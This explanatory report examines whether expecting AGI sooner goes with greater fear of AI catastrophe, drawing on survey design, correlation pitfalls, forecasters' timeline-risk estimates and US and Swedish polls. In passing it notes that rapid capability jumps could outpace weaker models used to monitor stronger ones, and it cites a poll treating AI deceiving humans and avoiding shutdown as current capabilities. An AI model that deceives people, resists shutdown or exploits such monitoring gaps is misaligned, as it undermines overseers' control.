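# Whether people who expect AGI sooner worry more about AI catastrophe

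## What is being compared, and why a correlation can mislead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. People who think about it disagree on how dangerous it will be and when it will arrive, with answers on timing from "it already has" to "never". In this report, "AI catastrophe" means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, the worst outcomes they discuss. It does not include job losses, however large.

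It seems natural that the people who expect AGI within a few years would also fear it most. Surveys can test whether they do, though the results depend heavily on how researchers ask. A single survey can seldom establish what causes any link between the two views. Whether someone who moves the date closer should, to stay consistent, also raise their estimate of the danger is a separate question of logic.

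### How surveys ask for a date

The simplest method is to ask for a number of years. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) asked US adults how many years away several AI milestones were, and also let them answer that a milestone had already happened or never would. Surveys of specialists usually ask for probabilities, to capture uncertainty as well, and do so in two formats. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, used both. In the fixed-years format, respondents said how likely a milestone was within 1, 5 and 10 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they said how many years it would take for the milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

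A survey can fix a probability and ask for the year, or fix a year and ask for the probability. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, described these formats as logically equivalent but reported that respondents did not treat them as equivalent on any of its forecasting questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those given fixed years. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. The description of the milestone also matters. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a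 50% chance by 2047, but when they asked about machines able to do every *occupation*, the 50% year was 2116.

Two question formats can also produce similar 50% dates but different probabilities for earlier and later years. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Some respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100 (the fixed-date format), and the rest gave years for 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probability format). Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's three answers to compare the formats. The 50% year was about 2050 in both, with no significant difference. But the median probability for 2034 was 30% in the fixed-date format and 14% in the fixed-probability format,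 and for 2100 it was 70% and 94%. If a study labeled people "early" for giving at least a 25% chance by 2034, at least half of the fixed-date group would qualify but under half of the fixed-probability group would, though nothing suggests that the two groups held different beliefs.

Part of the difference at the far end probably comes from people who doubt that AI will ever have subjective experience. The fixed-probability format required a year for 90%, and respondents could not enter "never". Someone who sees a 25% chance of "never" cannot answer accurately, because their probability never rises above 75%. When Dreksler and colleagues asked for the chance of "never" separately, the public's median answer was 25%, yet the public's median year for 90% was 2075.

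When respondents can answer "never", researchers have to decide how to count an answer that is not a number. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes whether AI would lead to machines that can do all types of jobs as well as humans. Those who said yes then picked a range of years. About 72% said no, and the researchers kept them in the totals as "never" because they considered that a view about timing and not a missing answer. On that count, 13% of respondents expected such machines within ten years. Excluding the "never" group raises the figure to 46% and moves the median from "never" to 11–15 years.

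Anthis and colleagues left "never" answers out of their medians, which can only make the medians shorter. The size of the "never" group also depends on the answer options. In one 2023 wave, 10% of respondents chose "never" when they had to say how many years away sentient AI was. When the question was whether AI could ever be sentient and "not sure" was an option, 24% said it never could.

### Risk estimate, worry and priority

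Concern about AI catastrophe can also be measured in different ways. A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to catastrophe, worry is how concerned they say they are, and priority is how much attention they think the problem should get. Results for the three differ a good deal even within one sample, though writers often treat them all as "fear of AI". In another 2023 wave of Anthis and colleagues' survey, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, 51.5% were somewhat or very concerned that it would end the human race, and 72.4% called AI safety one of the most important issues in the world.

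The AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave median probabilities of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 70% wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it does. These answers are consistent, because a 5% chance of extinction is a good reason to want more research. The priority people give to safety research also depends on how much work they think is already under way, which has little to do with how likely they think the disaster is.

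Worry is the least clear of the three. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and they note that a high answer could mean the scenario seems especially likely, especially disastrous, or both. Somebody who expects dangerous AI in sixty years could dread it and still mark it as a low concern for that period, so the measure of worry already depends partly on when people expect dangerous AI.

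Risk estimates can have the same problem. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to say how good or bad the long-run result would be, which doesn't require a view about when it will arrive. They also asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment within the next 100 years. If HLMI arrives later, there is less time for either to happen before that deadline.

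### What r measures

Researchers usually use a correlation, written r, to summarise how closely two answers move together. It runs from -1 to 1. Suppose five people estimate how many years away AGI is and how likely AI catastrophe is. Their average answers are 15 years and 15%.

| Person | Years until AGI | Risk estimate | Years minus average | Risk minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
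| A | 5 | 30% | -10 | +15 | -150 |
| B | 10 | 10% | -5 | -5 | +25 |
| C | 15 | 20% | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 5% | +5 | -10 | -50 |
| E | 25 | 10% | +10 | -5 | -50 |

The products add up to -225. The correlation, r, is this sum divided by the largest total that answers with this much spread could produce. That largest total is the square root of 250 × 400, or about 316, where 250 and 400 are the sums of the squared deviations in years and in risk, so r = -0.71. The minus sign means that fewer years go with more risk. If the researcher had asked for the probability of AGI by 2040 instead, people who expect AGI early would give a higher number, and the same pattern would produce a positive r. Anyone comparing two surveys has to check how each one asked about timing before concluding that they disagree.

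r can be strong even when people's risk estimates differ only slightly. If all five people gave estimates one-tenth as large, so that A said 3% instead of 30%, r would still be -0.71. In a small group, one person's answer can also change r a lot. If only A's estimate changed, from 30% to 10%, r would be -0.14.

The "never" answers are a problem here too, because they aren't numbers. One solution is to correlate people's ranks instead of their raw answers, with "never" ranked last. For the five people above, the rank correlation is -0.67. Adding a sixth person who says "never" and gives a risk of 0% strengthens it to -0.81. But that person's two answers are linked almost by definition, since someone who thinks AGI will never exist can hardly expect it to cause a catastrophe.

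### Five explanations for a link

Suppose a large survey finds a clear negative correlation between how many years away people think AGI is and how much they worry. The obvious explanation is that expecting AGI soon makes people worry more. Someone who comes to believe that AGI is three years away may decide that nobody will have made it safe by then, and may start to think of it as something that will happen to them and their children. If this explanation is right, changing when a person expects AGI should change how much they worry.

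Reverse causation would produce the same correlation. A person who dreads AI may read more about it, spend time with others who dread it, and adopt their forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Dread may also directly make AGI feel closer, perhaps through the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks by whether something feels good or bad. Following the same people over time helps because it shows whether their forecasts or their worry changed first, but most surveys cannot do this. Anthis and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken an earlier wave, so their data can show that US opinion shifted, but not whether the people who came to expect AGI sooner were the ones who grew more worried.

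Even knowing which belief changed first would not show that it caused the other, because a third factor might shift both, one faster than the other. Belief in rapid AI progress is an obvious candidate. Grace and colleagues presented researchers with the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. Somebody who finds the argument convincing has a reason to expect AGI early, since partial automation should already speed up research, and a reason to think there will be little time to correct mistakes. If that person were persuaded only that AGI will arrive later, they might stay just as worried. Researchers can measure a suspected common cause and check whether the link disappears among people who agree about it, but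 they can do this only for causes they thought to measure. A common cause can also hide a link. For example, enthusiasm for the technology might lead people to expect AGI sooner but worry less about the risk.

The wording of the questions may also produce the correlation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) includes the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Anyone who agrees with it reports a late date and a low level of worry in one answer. Fors Connolly and colleagues asked when AI would lead to superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control, and a date for that is a date for the catastrophe itself. Researchers can check for this problem by asking about the date and the danger separately and seeing whether the correlation remains.

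Finally, the correlation depends on who answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended an event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. When nearly everyone in a sample is worried, the level of worry varies little, so r shrinks. If either expecting AGI soon or strongly fearing catastrophe is enough to make people take part, the sample can show a link that does not exist outside it. Surveys of experts can also be skewed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that they may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. One precaution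 is to keep the specific topic out of the invitation. Dreksler and colleagues told the researchers they invited only that the survey was about AI, although just 6% of those who received the email took part. A better check is to compare the sample with one drawn at random from the whole population.

### Why random assignment helps

In Grace and colleagues' survey, AI researchers were randomly assigned different question formats. One group put HLMI 17 years away and another put it 34 years away. Without random assignment, the gap might have arisen because the second group was older, more sceptical, or working in a slower part of the field. Across hundreds of people, random assignment tends to even out such differences, including ones nobody measured, so the gap can be attributed to the format, apart from some chance variation.

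An experimenter can vary the expected date in the same way. One random group sees evidence that AGI will come soon, another sees evidence that it will come late, and both are asked how worried they are. If the first group worries more, reverse causation cannot be the reason, because participants' earlier worry did not influence which evidence they saw. A prior belief in rapid progress cannot be the reason either, since it should be equally common in both groups. The experimenter also needs a manipulation check, which asks participants when they expect AGI to test whether the evidence changed their expectations. If it did not, finding no difference in worry would not show whether expecting AGI sooner affects worry.

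Such an experiment tests only whether expected dates affect worry. To test whether worry makes people expect AGI sooner, researchers would have to frighten or reassure people at random and then ask them when they expect AGI. Both effects could be real. Randomisation does not fix a bad question or make volunteers representative of the public. A message about dates may also change other beliefs. A reader who learns that experts expect AGI in three years may conclude that AI is already far more powerful than they had thought, and worry for that reason, even if the two messages differ only in the date.

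## How much the arrival date should change a consistent forecast

Two people can agree about how dangerous AGI would be and still give different risk estimates, because they expect it at different times. How far apart their estimates should be is a matter of arithmetic. If an AI catastrophe cannot happen before AGI exists, the chance of one by some year H is

P(catastrophe by H) = Σ P(AGI arrives in year t) × P(catastrophe by H, given that AGI arrives in year t)

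where Σ means adding up the products for every year t up to H. The first probability in each product comes from a person's view of when AGI will arrive. The second comes from their view of how dangerous it is and how quickly harm would follow.

Suppose Ana gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 and Ben gives it 30%. Both think AGI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever it comes, and both expect any catastrophe to follow quickly. Each person's risk of AGI catastrophe by 2050 is then about a tenth of their chance of AGI by 2050, which is about 8% for Ana and 3% for Ben.

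If researchers surveyed hundreds of people who all shared this view of the danger, the correlation (r) between their forecasts of AGI by 2050 and of catastrophe by 2050 would be 1. The deadline alone would create this correlation, without any fear or bias. If the question had no deadline, Ana and Ben would both answer 10%, provided both are sure that AGI will arrive eventually. If Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that it never will, he should answer 8%.

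In real samples, people also disagree about how dangerous AGI would be. If Ben put the risk given AGI at 50%, his risk by 2050 would be 15%, nearly double Ana's, despite his later date. So even among people with consistent forecasts, the correlation between expected date and risk may be weak when their views on danger vary more than their views on dates.

### What a deadline does to the answer

Under current forecasts, this effect could be substantial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming that it will, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The table uses a hypothetical person who holds exactly those views, puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AGI arrives, and expects any harm to follow quickly.

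| Deadline | Chance of AGI by then | Risk of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 2% |
| 2050 | 40% | 4% |
| 2065 | 60% | 6% |
| 2100 | 80% | 8% |

All four answers are right for the same person. Early and late forecasters' answers differ much less with a distant deadline, like the 100-year one that Grace and colleagues used, than with a 2050 deadline, because late forecasters also think AGI will probably arrive before the distant one.

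The deadline also matters if harm takes a while to follow AGI. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long after AGI humanity would reach a "point of no return", when people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this happens within three years of AGI and a 50% chance that it happens within ten. He also gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate humanity. If these estimates are independent, AGI in 2040 would imply a 10% chance of passing the point of no return by 2050 with an AI that wants to eliminate humanity, while AGI in 2047 would imply a 5% chance. The second figure is lower because more of the danger falls after 2050, not because the AI is safer.

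Alexander's own estimate has no deadline. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return, but he still leaves his overall p(doom), a common nickname for a person's risk estimate, at about 20%. This is partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". If he had been estimating the risk by 2050, a pause of several decades would have been a reason to lower his figure a great deal.

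Another option is to ask about a fixed period after AGI arrives. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) does this on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecast stood at 2% in October 2025. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2070 would then consider the same length of time. But on Alexander's figures, more than half of the points of no return would come more than five years after AGI, and the question also leaves out a permanent loss of control that people survive.

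### Estimates of how the danger changes with the date

Ana and Ben assumed that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If early AGI is more dangerous, someone who expects it early should give a higher risk estimate even when the question has no deadline. A few forecasters have tried to estimate how much higher it should be.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 50% if somebody had built superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field) in 2022. This figure is a compromise between two others. McAleese thought the risk could be 90% or more with no work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), while the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for this century was 10%, which already allows for a serious effort to reduce the danger.

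McAleese then guessed that each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point, so the problem would take around fifty years to solve. Research might slow down once people had solved the easier problems, but the number of researchers was growing, and their experiments would become more relevant as they got a better idea of what the first superintelligence would look like. McAleese assumed that these effects would roughly cancel out and keep the rate steady.

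McAleese calls the numbers very uncertain but considers an estimate within a factor of ten good enough for comparing AI with other threats, some of which are thousands of times smaller. That is too imprecise for deciding how much an expected date should matter. If each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, thirty years lowers it by 30 points, but if the yearly reduction is a tenth of a point, the total is only three.

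In *Forecasting thread* (2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland asked readers of two online forums about the same relationship. He also gave his own estimates and the probability that AGI would arrive in each period.

| AGI arrives | Lifland's chance of this | Risk given arrival then | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
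| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |

The last column adds up to 50.45%, which matches the overall risk of about 50% he started with. The calculation uses the same formula, but with periods instead of single years and no deadline.

Lifland's numbers fall slowly because he thought the date mattered a lot in only some of the ways humanity might succeed. He gave a 10% chance that alignment would be fairly easy, in which case extra years would hardly matter. He gave 20% to success mainly through hard technical work, where he thought time would help most. He gave another 20% to technical work combined with strong coordination to slow AI down, but he was unsure whether a later date would help at all in that case. It might bring more warning incidents, but the companies or countries then in the lead might care less about safety.

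Suppose one person is certain that AGI will arrive in 2029 and another is certain it will arrive in 2059. If both accept Lifland's estimates, their risk estimates are 60% and 50%. If both accept McAleese's line and assume that AGI leads to superintelligence almost at once, their risk estimates are 43% and 13%. The same change in date could therefore justify a consistent person changing their risk estimate by 10 or 30 percentage points, depending on whose estimates they accept.

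Many of Lifland's readers gave the date more weight than he did. Their median forecast for the risk of catastrophe was about 86% if AGI arrived before 2025, 65% if it arrived in the 2030s and roughly a third if it arrived after 2060. About three dozen people answered for both the earliest and the latest period, and all but two gave the later one a lower risk. These were volunteers from forums where worry about AI is common, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other people would conclude. Even within this group, forecasts of the risk given AGI in the 2030s ranged from 3% to 96%, a much wider range than most people's own answers covered across the different dates.

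### Why early AGI might be more dangerous

People usually expect later AGI to be safer because it leaves more time for safety research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that the number of researchers should also grow. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this research, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, a field would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Governments and other funders would also have had longer to notice the problem.

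How much those years reduce the risk depends on how well the work is done. Alexander estimates a 20-point difference in risk between a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, and a mediocre team rushed by its company. Because the teams also differ in skill and computing power, the effect of the date alone should be smaller.

Forethought's other main argument is that if AI automates AI research early, the progress that follows would tend to be fast. AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software improves fastest and is probably the easiest to automate, so it would probably drive an early acceleration. Many plans for preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, and a sudden jump in ability could leave the weaker models too far behind to do this.

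*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives a reason to doubt that calendar time before AGI matters most. One of its models assumes that safety work goes at a moderate pace until AGI is technically possible, then speeds up sharply because researchers can test the real system. The fastest progress lasts weeks or months, and fairly fast progress continues for about another year. After several more years, little further improvement is available. If that is right, AGI in 2030 followed by a two-year pause before deployment could be safer than AGI in 2035 with no pause. But the speed-up is an assumption, and a company under pressure from competitors might skip the pause.

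### Why later AGI might not be safer

Waiting can also make AGI more dangerous. Chips keep getting cheaper and faster, so if a breakthrough comes later, developers could have a large amount of spare computing power to run it on, which researchers call a hardware overhang. McAleese argues that an overhang would let more organisations build superintelligence, including small ones that could not afford a safety team. Competition between them would be fiercer, and governments would find it harder to coordinate or even identify them. Bostrom adds that AI might advance explosively if a pause on its development ended after years of progress in chips and algorithms, and the world would not have had the chance to adapt to weaker systems. A pause might also shift the work to less scrupulous developers or into secret programmes.

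The kind of AI could change too. Developers first train today's models on human writing, which teaches them a lot about human values. Forethought contrasts this with AI that learns from scratch to win strategy games, which would probably be much harder to teach human goals. AGI that arrives soon is more likely to resemble current models, so if current models are unusually safe, an early arrival would be safer in that respect. Forethought considers this the best argument for earlier AGI being safer, but still judges the risk of takeover to be lower on longer timelines, without estimating how much lower.

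People also object to delay because humanity would face other dangers for longer without help from a safe superintelligence. McAleese uses Ord's figures to put the risk from other new technologies, mainly engineered pandemics and threats nobody has foreseen, at about 8% this century. Alexander guesses that a 30-year pause would carry a 5% chance of self-destruction through biological weapons, 5% through nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a version of Forethought's note with an appendix, gives lower estimates. Mia Taylor puts the chance of other catastrophes over roughly the next century at 3% if AI automates its own research by 2027 and 5% if that happens by 2045. William MacAskill's figures are 1.5% and 4.5%.

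These dangers matter to anyone deciding whether to delay AI, but they give little reason to raise the estimated risk of *AI* catastrophe. A pandemic that ended civilisation would prevent one. Some dangers could still raise the risk indirectly. As McAleese points out, war or worsening relations between powerful countries could make them build AI more recklessly.

### Late because it is hard, or late because of a delay

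How a late arrival affects risk can depend on why AGI is late. If each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, progress would probably stay slow after AGI arrives, which would give people more time to react. If governments instead banned AGI for years while chips kept improving, progress after the ban could be very fast, making AGI more dangerous even if it arrived in the same year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expected AGI early, raised this problem in a comment on Lifland's thread. His risk estimates were 95% for AGI before 2025, 75% for the 2030s and 50% for any date after 2040, and he was surprised that the later figures were so high. He said that if he had expected AGI late all along, his overall risk estimate would have been below 50%. But when he imagined AGI arriving in 2042, he had to consider how his forecast could have been so wrong. Perhaps a frightening accident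 in 2025 had led to a ban that held for 15 years, until North Korea built AGI anyway. He thought such worlds would be more dangerous than ones where AI had simply turned out to be difficult.

Kokotajlo's 50% estimate for a late AGI is therefore a poor guide to what someone who has always expected AGI in the 2040s would say. That person probably expects AI progress to be slow and difficult in general, so a survey comparing the two would reflect their disagreement about AI progress as well as about dates.

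## Surveys of the public in the United States and Sweden

The general public is a good group in which to look for a link between when people expect AGI and how much they worry about it, because it includes people who think AGI is two years away, people who think it will never arrive, and many who had not considered the question before. Since 2018, at least four large public surveys, three in the United States and one in Sweden, have covered both when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. None of their published reports includes a correlation between expected dates and concern. They do contain less direct evidence, much of it about whether people expect AGI at all.

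### Early dates and widespread concern in 2023

The 2023 supplement to the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, in which about half of respondents agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, comes closest to addressing this question. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 and weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. They asked people to guess how many years it would be until somebody created the first "artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence". Among those who didn't answer "never", the median guess was 2 years for AGI and 5 years for each of the others.

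The Sentience Institute, which runs AIMS, compared these very early dates with the Metaculus community forecast, which in December 2023 put AGI about nine years away. Concern was also widespread. Half of respondents thought extinction likely, and 49% thought AI development was moving too fast, compared with 2.5% who thought it too slow.

Both results describe the sample as a whole, so we can't conclude from them that Americans were worried because they expected AGI so soon. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 50 expect AGI within two years and 48 think AI is likely to cause extinction. All 48 could be among the people who expect AGI soon, or none of them could. The totals would be the same in both cases, but the correlation between expected years until AGI and fear of extinction would be strongly negative in the first and strongly positive in the second.

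Pauketat and colleagues calculated many correlations between individuals' answers. They combined related questions into scores, such as perceived risk and trust in AI, and correlated these scores with each other and with a few single questions, such as support for a bill of rights for sentient AI. They did not report how any of the three dates correlated with any measure of concern, but they published the data, so another researcher could calculate this.

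People who saw AI as an existential risk also tended to see it as a threat to themselves and their country, and to support bans on some kinds of AI development. They trusted AI less, felt less positive about it, and were less inclined to think that chatbots have minds. The last result is a little surprising if people fear AI because current systems impress them. However, the score for perceived mind included how friendly people thought chatbots were and how well they upheld human values, as well as their analytical thinking, so a low score may just mean that someone dislikes or distrusts chatbots.

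The AGI date would be hard to interpret even if somebody calculated the missing correlation. Pauketat and colleagues deliberately left "AGI", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" undefined to learn how people responded to the terms themselves. This report uses "AGI" to mean roughly the same thing as human-level AI, but respondents' median date for AGI was three years earlier. Many people may have understood "AGI" as something weaker, perhaps a slightly better chatbot, which would give them no reason to fear extinction. Some of the gap could also come from different people answering "never" to each question, since the medians exclude them. The date for human-level AI is probably a better measure of when people expect AGI in this report's sense.

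The order of the questions is another complication, because respondents answered the questions about extinction and safety before they gave any dates. If fear makes AGI feel closer, thinking about extinction first might have led everyone to give earlier dates.

### Americans also expected AGI soon in 2018

Early forecasts for AGI were common well before ChatGPT. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. This is a lower bar than Grace and colleagues' definition, which covers every task. Zhang and Dafoe published the results in *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a report from GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

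| Year | Median probability of high-level machine intelligence | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 54% | 30–70% |
| 2038 | 70% | 50–88% |
| 2068 | 88% | 70–97% |

When Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers using the method from an earlier survey of AI researchers, the 50% date was 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. The difference in definitions probably explains little of this gap. A 2017 pilot survey used another definition, "human-level AI" that matches an average person, and the public's median probability for 2027 was still 44%.

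Zhang and Dafoe also asked people how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be, supposing such machines could exist one day. About 34% expected harm, including 12% who thought the effect could be extremely bad, possibly leading to human extinction. More than a quarter expected a good outcome, and 18% said they didn't know. The 12% is the share of people who picked that answer, so it can't be compared directly with the 9% average probability that AI researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome.

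This question is well suited to testing whether people think early AGI would be more dangerous, because it has no deadline. But the published analysis does not compare people's timing forecasts with the outcomes they expect. GovAI's *Appendix C* breaks down the forecasts by demographic group, and it correlates the expected outcome only with support for developing high-level machine intelligence (r = 0.69). The only part of the appendix that connects timing with good or bad effects is an experiment that varied the time frame of a question about jobs.

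The 195 respondents with a computer science or engineering degree expected AGI somewhat later, giving a median probability of 73% that it would arrive by 2068, compared with 88% for everybody else. After Zhang and Dafoe accounted for programming experience and other background factors, these respondents were no more supportive of developing AGI than other people. This is only weak evidence against the idea that expecting AGI later makes people more comfortable with it, because a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed among so few respondents.

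In the same survey, the public expected advanced AI soon but did not rank it high among the world's dangers. Respondents rated the likelihood of 15 global risks, including climate change, wars and pandemics. Harmful consequences of AI tied for last with harm from synthetic biology, at an average of 45%. In 2023 the public still expected advanced AI soon, and roughly half of the AIMS sample agreed that AI is likely to cause extinction. The questions were too different to show how much concern had grown. But expecting advanced AI soon cannot alone explain the high concern in 2023, since the public already held that expectation in 2018.

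### Whether AI will surpass people, and when

Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, looked more closely at the beliefs of worried people. They polled 2,444 US adults for the think tank Rethink Priorities on 14 April 2023 and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the US population. They asked about worry and likelihood separately, because a question about "concern" can mix the two.

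Respondents were much less alarmed than those in AIMS a few weeks later. About 72% said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within the next 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50. When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

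The wording probably explains much of the difference from AIMS. People could agree that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" without thinking about a deadline, and Pauketat and colleagues counted only people who had an opinion.

Elsey and Moss then tested how strongly three beliefs were associated with worry. Expecting AI to do more harm than good overall had the strongest association, followed by believing that AI might cause extinction within 50 years, and then by believing that AI would become more intelligent than people. They suggest that job losses and damage to society may be easier to imagine than extinction, and therefore more likely to cause everyday worry. They also mention a simpler possibility, that answers to the question about good and harm reflect everything people like or dislike about AI.

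Expecting powerful AI could still have a large effect on worry despite these results. The model isolated the effect of each belief by comparing people whose other answers about AI were the same. Suppose a woman becomes convinced that AI will surpass people, concludes that it may wipe them out, and starts to worry. The model would compare her with others who think extinction equally likely, so it would attribute most of her worry to her belief about extinction, even though her belief about AI's intelligence came first.

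The poll also has no data on when respondents expected AGI. Respondents said how likely AI was to *ultimately* become more intelligent than people, and 67% considered it at least moderately likely. Someone who expected this in 2025 could give the same answer as someone who expected it in 2150. The poll can therefore show how worry relates to whether people expect such AI, but not to when they expect it.

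If worry depends on whether people expect AGI at all, it can look as if it depends on when they expect it. Suppose that 30 people expect AGI within ten years, 30 expect it later and 40 say it will never arrive. In each of the two groups that expect AGI, 40% are worried, compared with 10% of the "never" group. The expected date therefore makes no difference among people who expect AGI. But a researcher who compared the first 30 people with everyone else would find that 40% were worried against 23%, and expecting AGI soon would seem to nearly double the chance of worrying. To show that the date matters, a survey needs to compare people who all expect AGI, but at different dates.

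Differences between demographic groups can also hide a link between expecting powerful AI and worrying about it. In Elsey and Moss's poll, women were more doubtful than men that AI would surpass human intelligence, but more likely to support a pause in AI research and less likely to expect AI to do good. Older adults were also more doubtful about superhuman AI and less inclined to expect extinction, yet the oldest group seemed to support a pause the most. Even if expecting powerful AI went with more worry among men and among women, the link could look weaker when the two groups are combined.

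### People who know more about AI

Two and a half years later, many US adults still expected advanced AI soon. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, reports interviews with 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. About 49% expected "expert-level AI" within two years, and the same share expected "superhuman AI" within five. Unlike AIMS, this survey defined the terms. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI meant systems far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

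About two-thirds of respondents put the chance of "significant harm to humanity" above 60% if developers built advanced AI without proper safeguards. Someone who trusted developers to use good safeguards could give the same answer and expect no harm, so this is not an overall risk estimate. "Significant harm" also includes outcomes much less severe than extinction or a permanent loss of control. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. Before answering, respondents read that several companies were working on these systems and that critics warned of significant or extreme risks. This could have made respondents both expect the systems sooner and worry more about them.

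*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the poll, gives the full results. It breaks down the answers by age, income, party, education and knowledge of AI, but not by when people expect AGI. The comparison by knowledge is the most useful here. The pollsters tested people on what current AI can and cannot do, and sorted them by score.

| Score on the test | Share of adults | Expect superhuman AI to be developed | Consider possible extinction a good reason not to develop it |
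|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 77% | 79% |
| Moderate | 61% | 66% | 65% |
| Low | 15% | 54% | 48% |

People who scored higher on the test of AI knowledge were more likely to expect superhuman AI and to take the risk of extinction seriously. This fits the idea that both beliefs have a common cause, such as how capable people think AI already is. But the test was not a neutral measure of knowledge, because its correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. Most people got those questions wrong, and anyone who already believed such things would score higher and also have a reason to fear AI.

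When people rated their own knowledge, more knowledge went with less caution. People who described their knowledge as advanced or expert were more likely than average to think that superhuman AI would be prevented (36% compared with 23%), and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. Like the low scorers on the test, they were less likely than average to expect superhuman AI to be built and more open to letting companies develop it freely. So across these groups, expecting superhuman AI seems to go with caution about it. But these answers are again about whether such AI will be built, not when. People might also say that it will be prevented because they trust the government to stop it, rather than because they doubt the technology.

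### Faster progress and higher unemployment

The most recent US evidence comes closer to comparing timing and fear in the same individuals, although the fear is about jobs. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. The surveys took place in August 2026 and covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to the Korean-language summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

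Among both staff at AI companies and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work by 2030 also expected higher unemployment, and this link was similarly strong in both groups. Sacher and colleagues found that the groups differed greatly in how fast they expected AI to improve, but hardly at all in what they thought this would mean for employment. If the same were true of catastrophe, staff at AI companies would worry more than the public because they expect faster progress.

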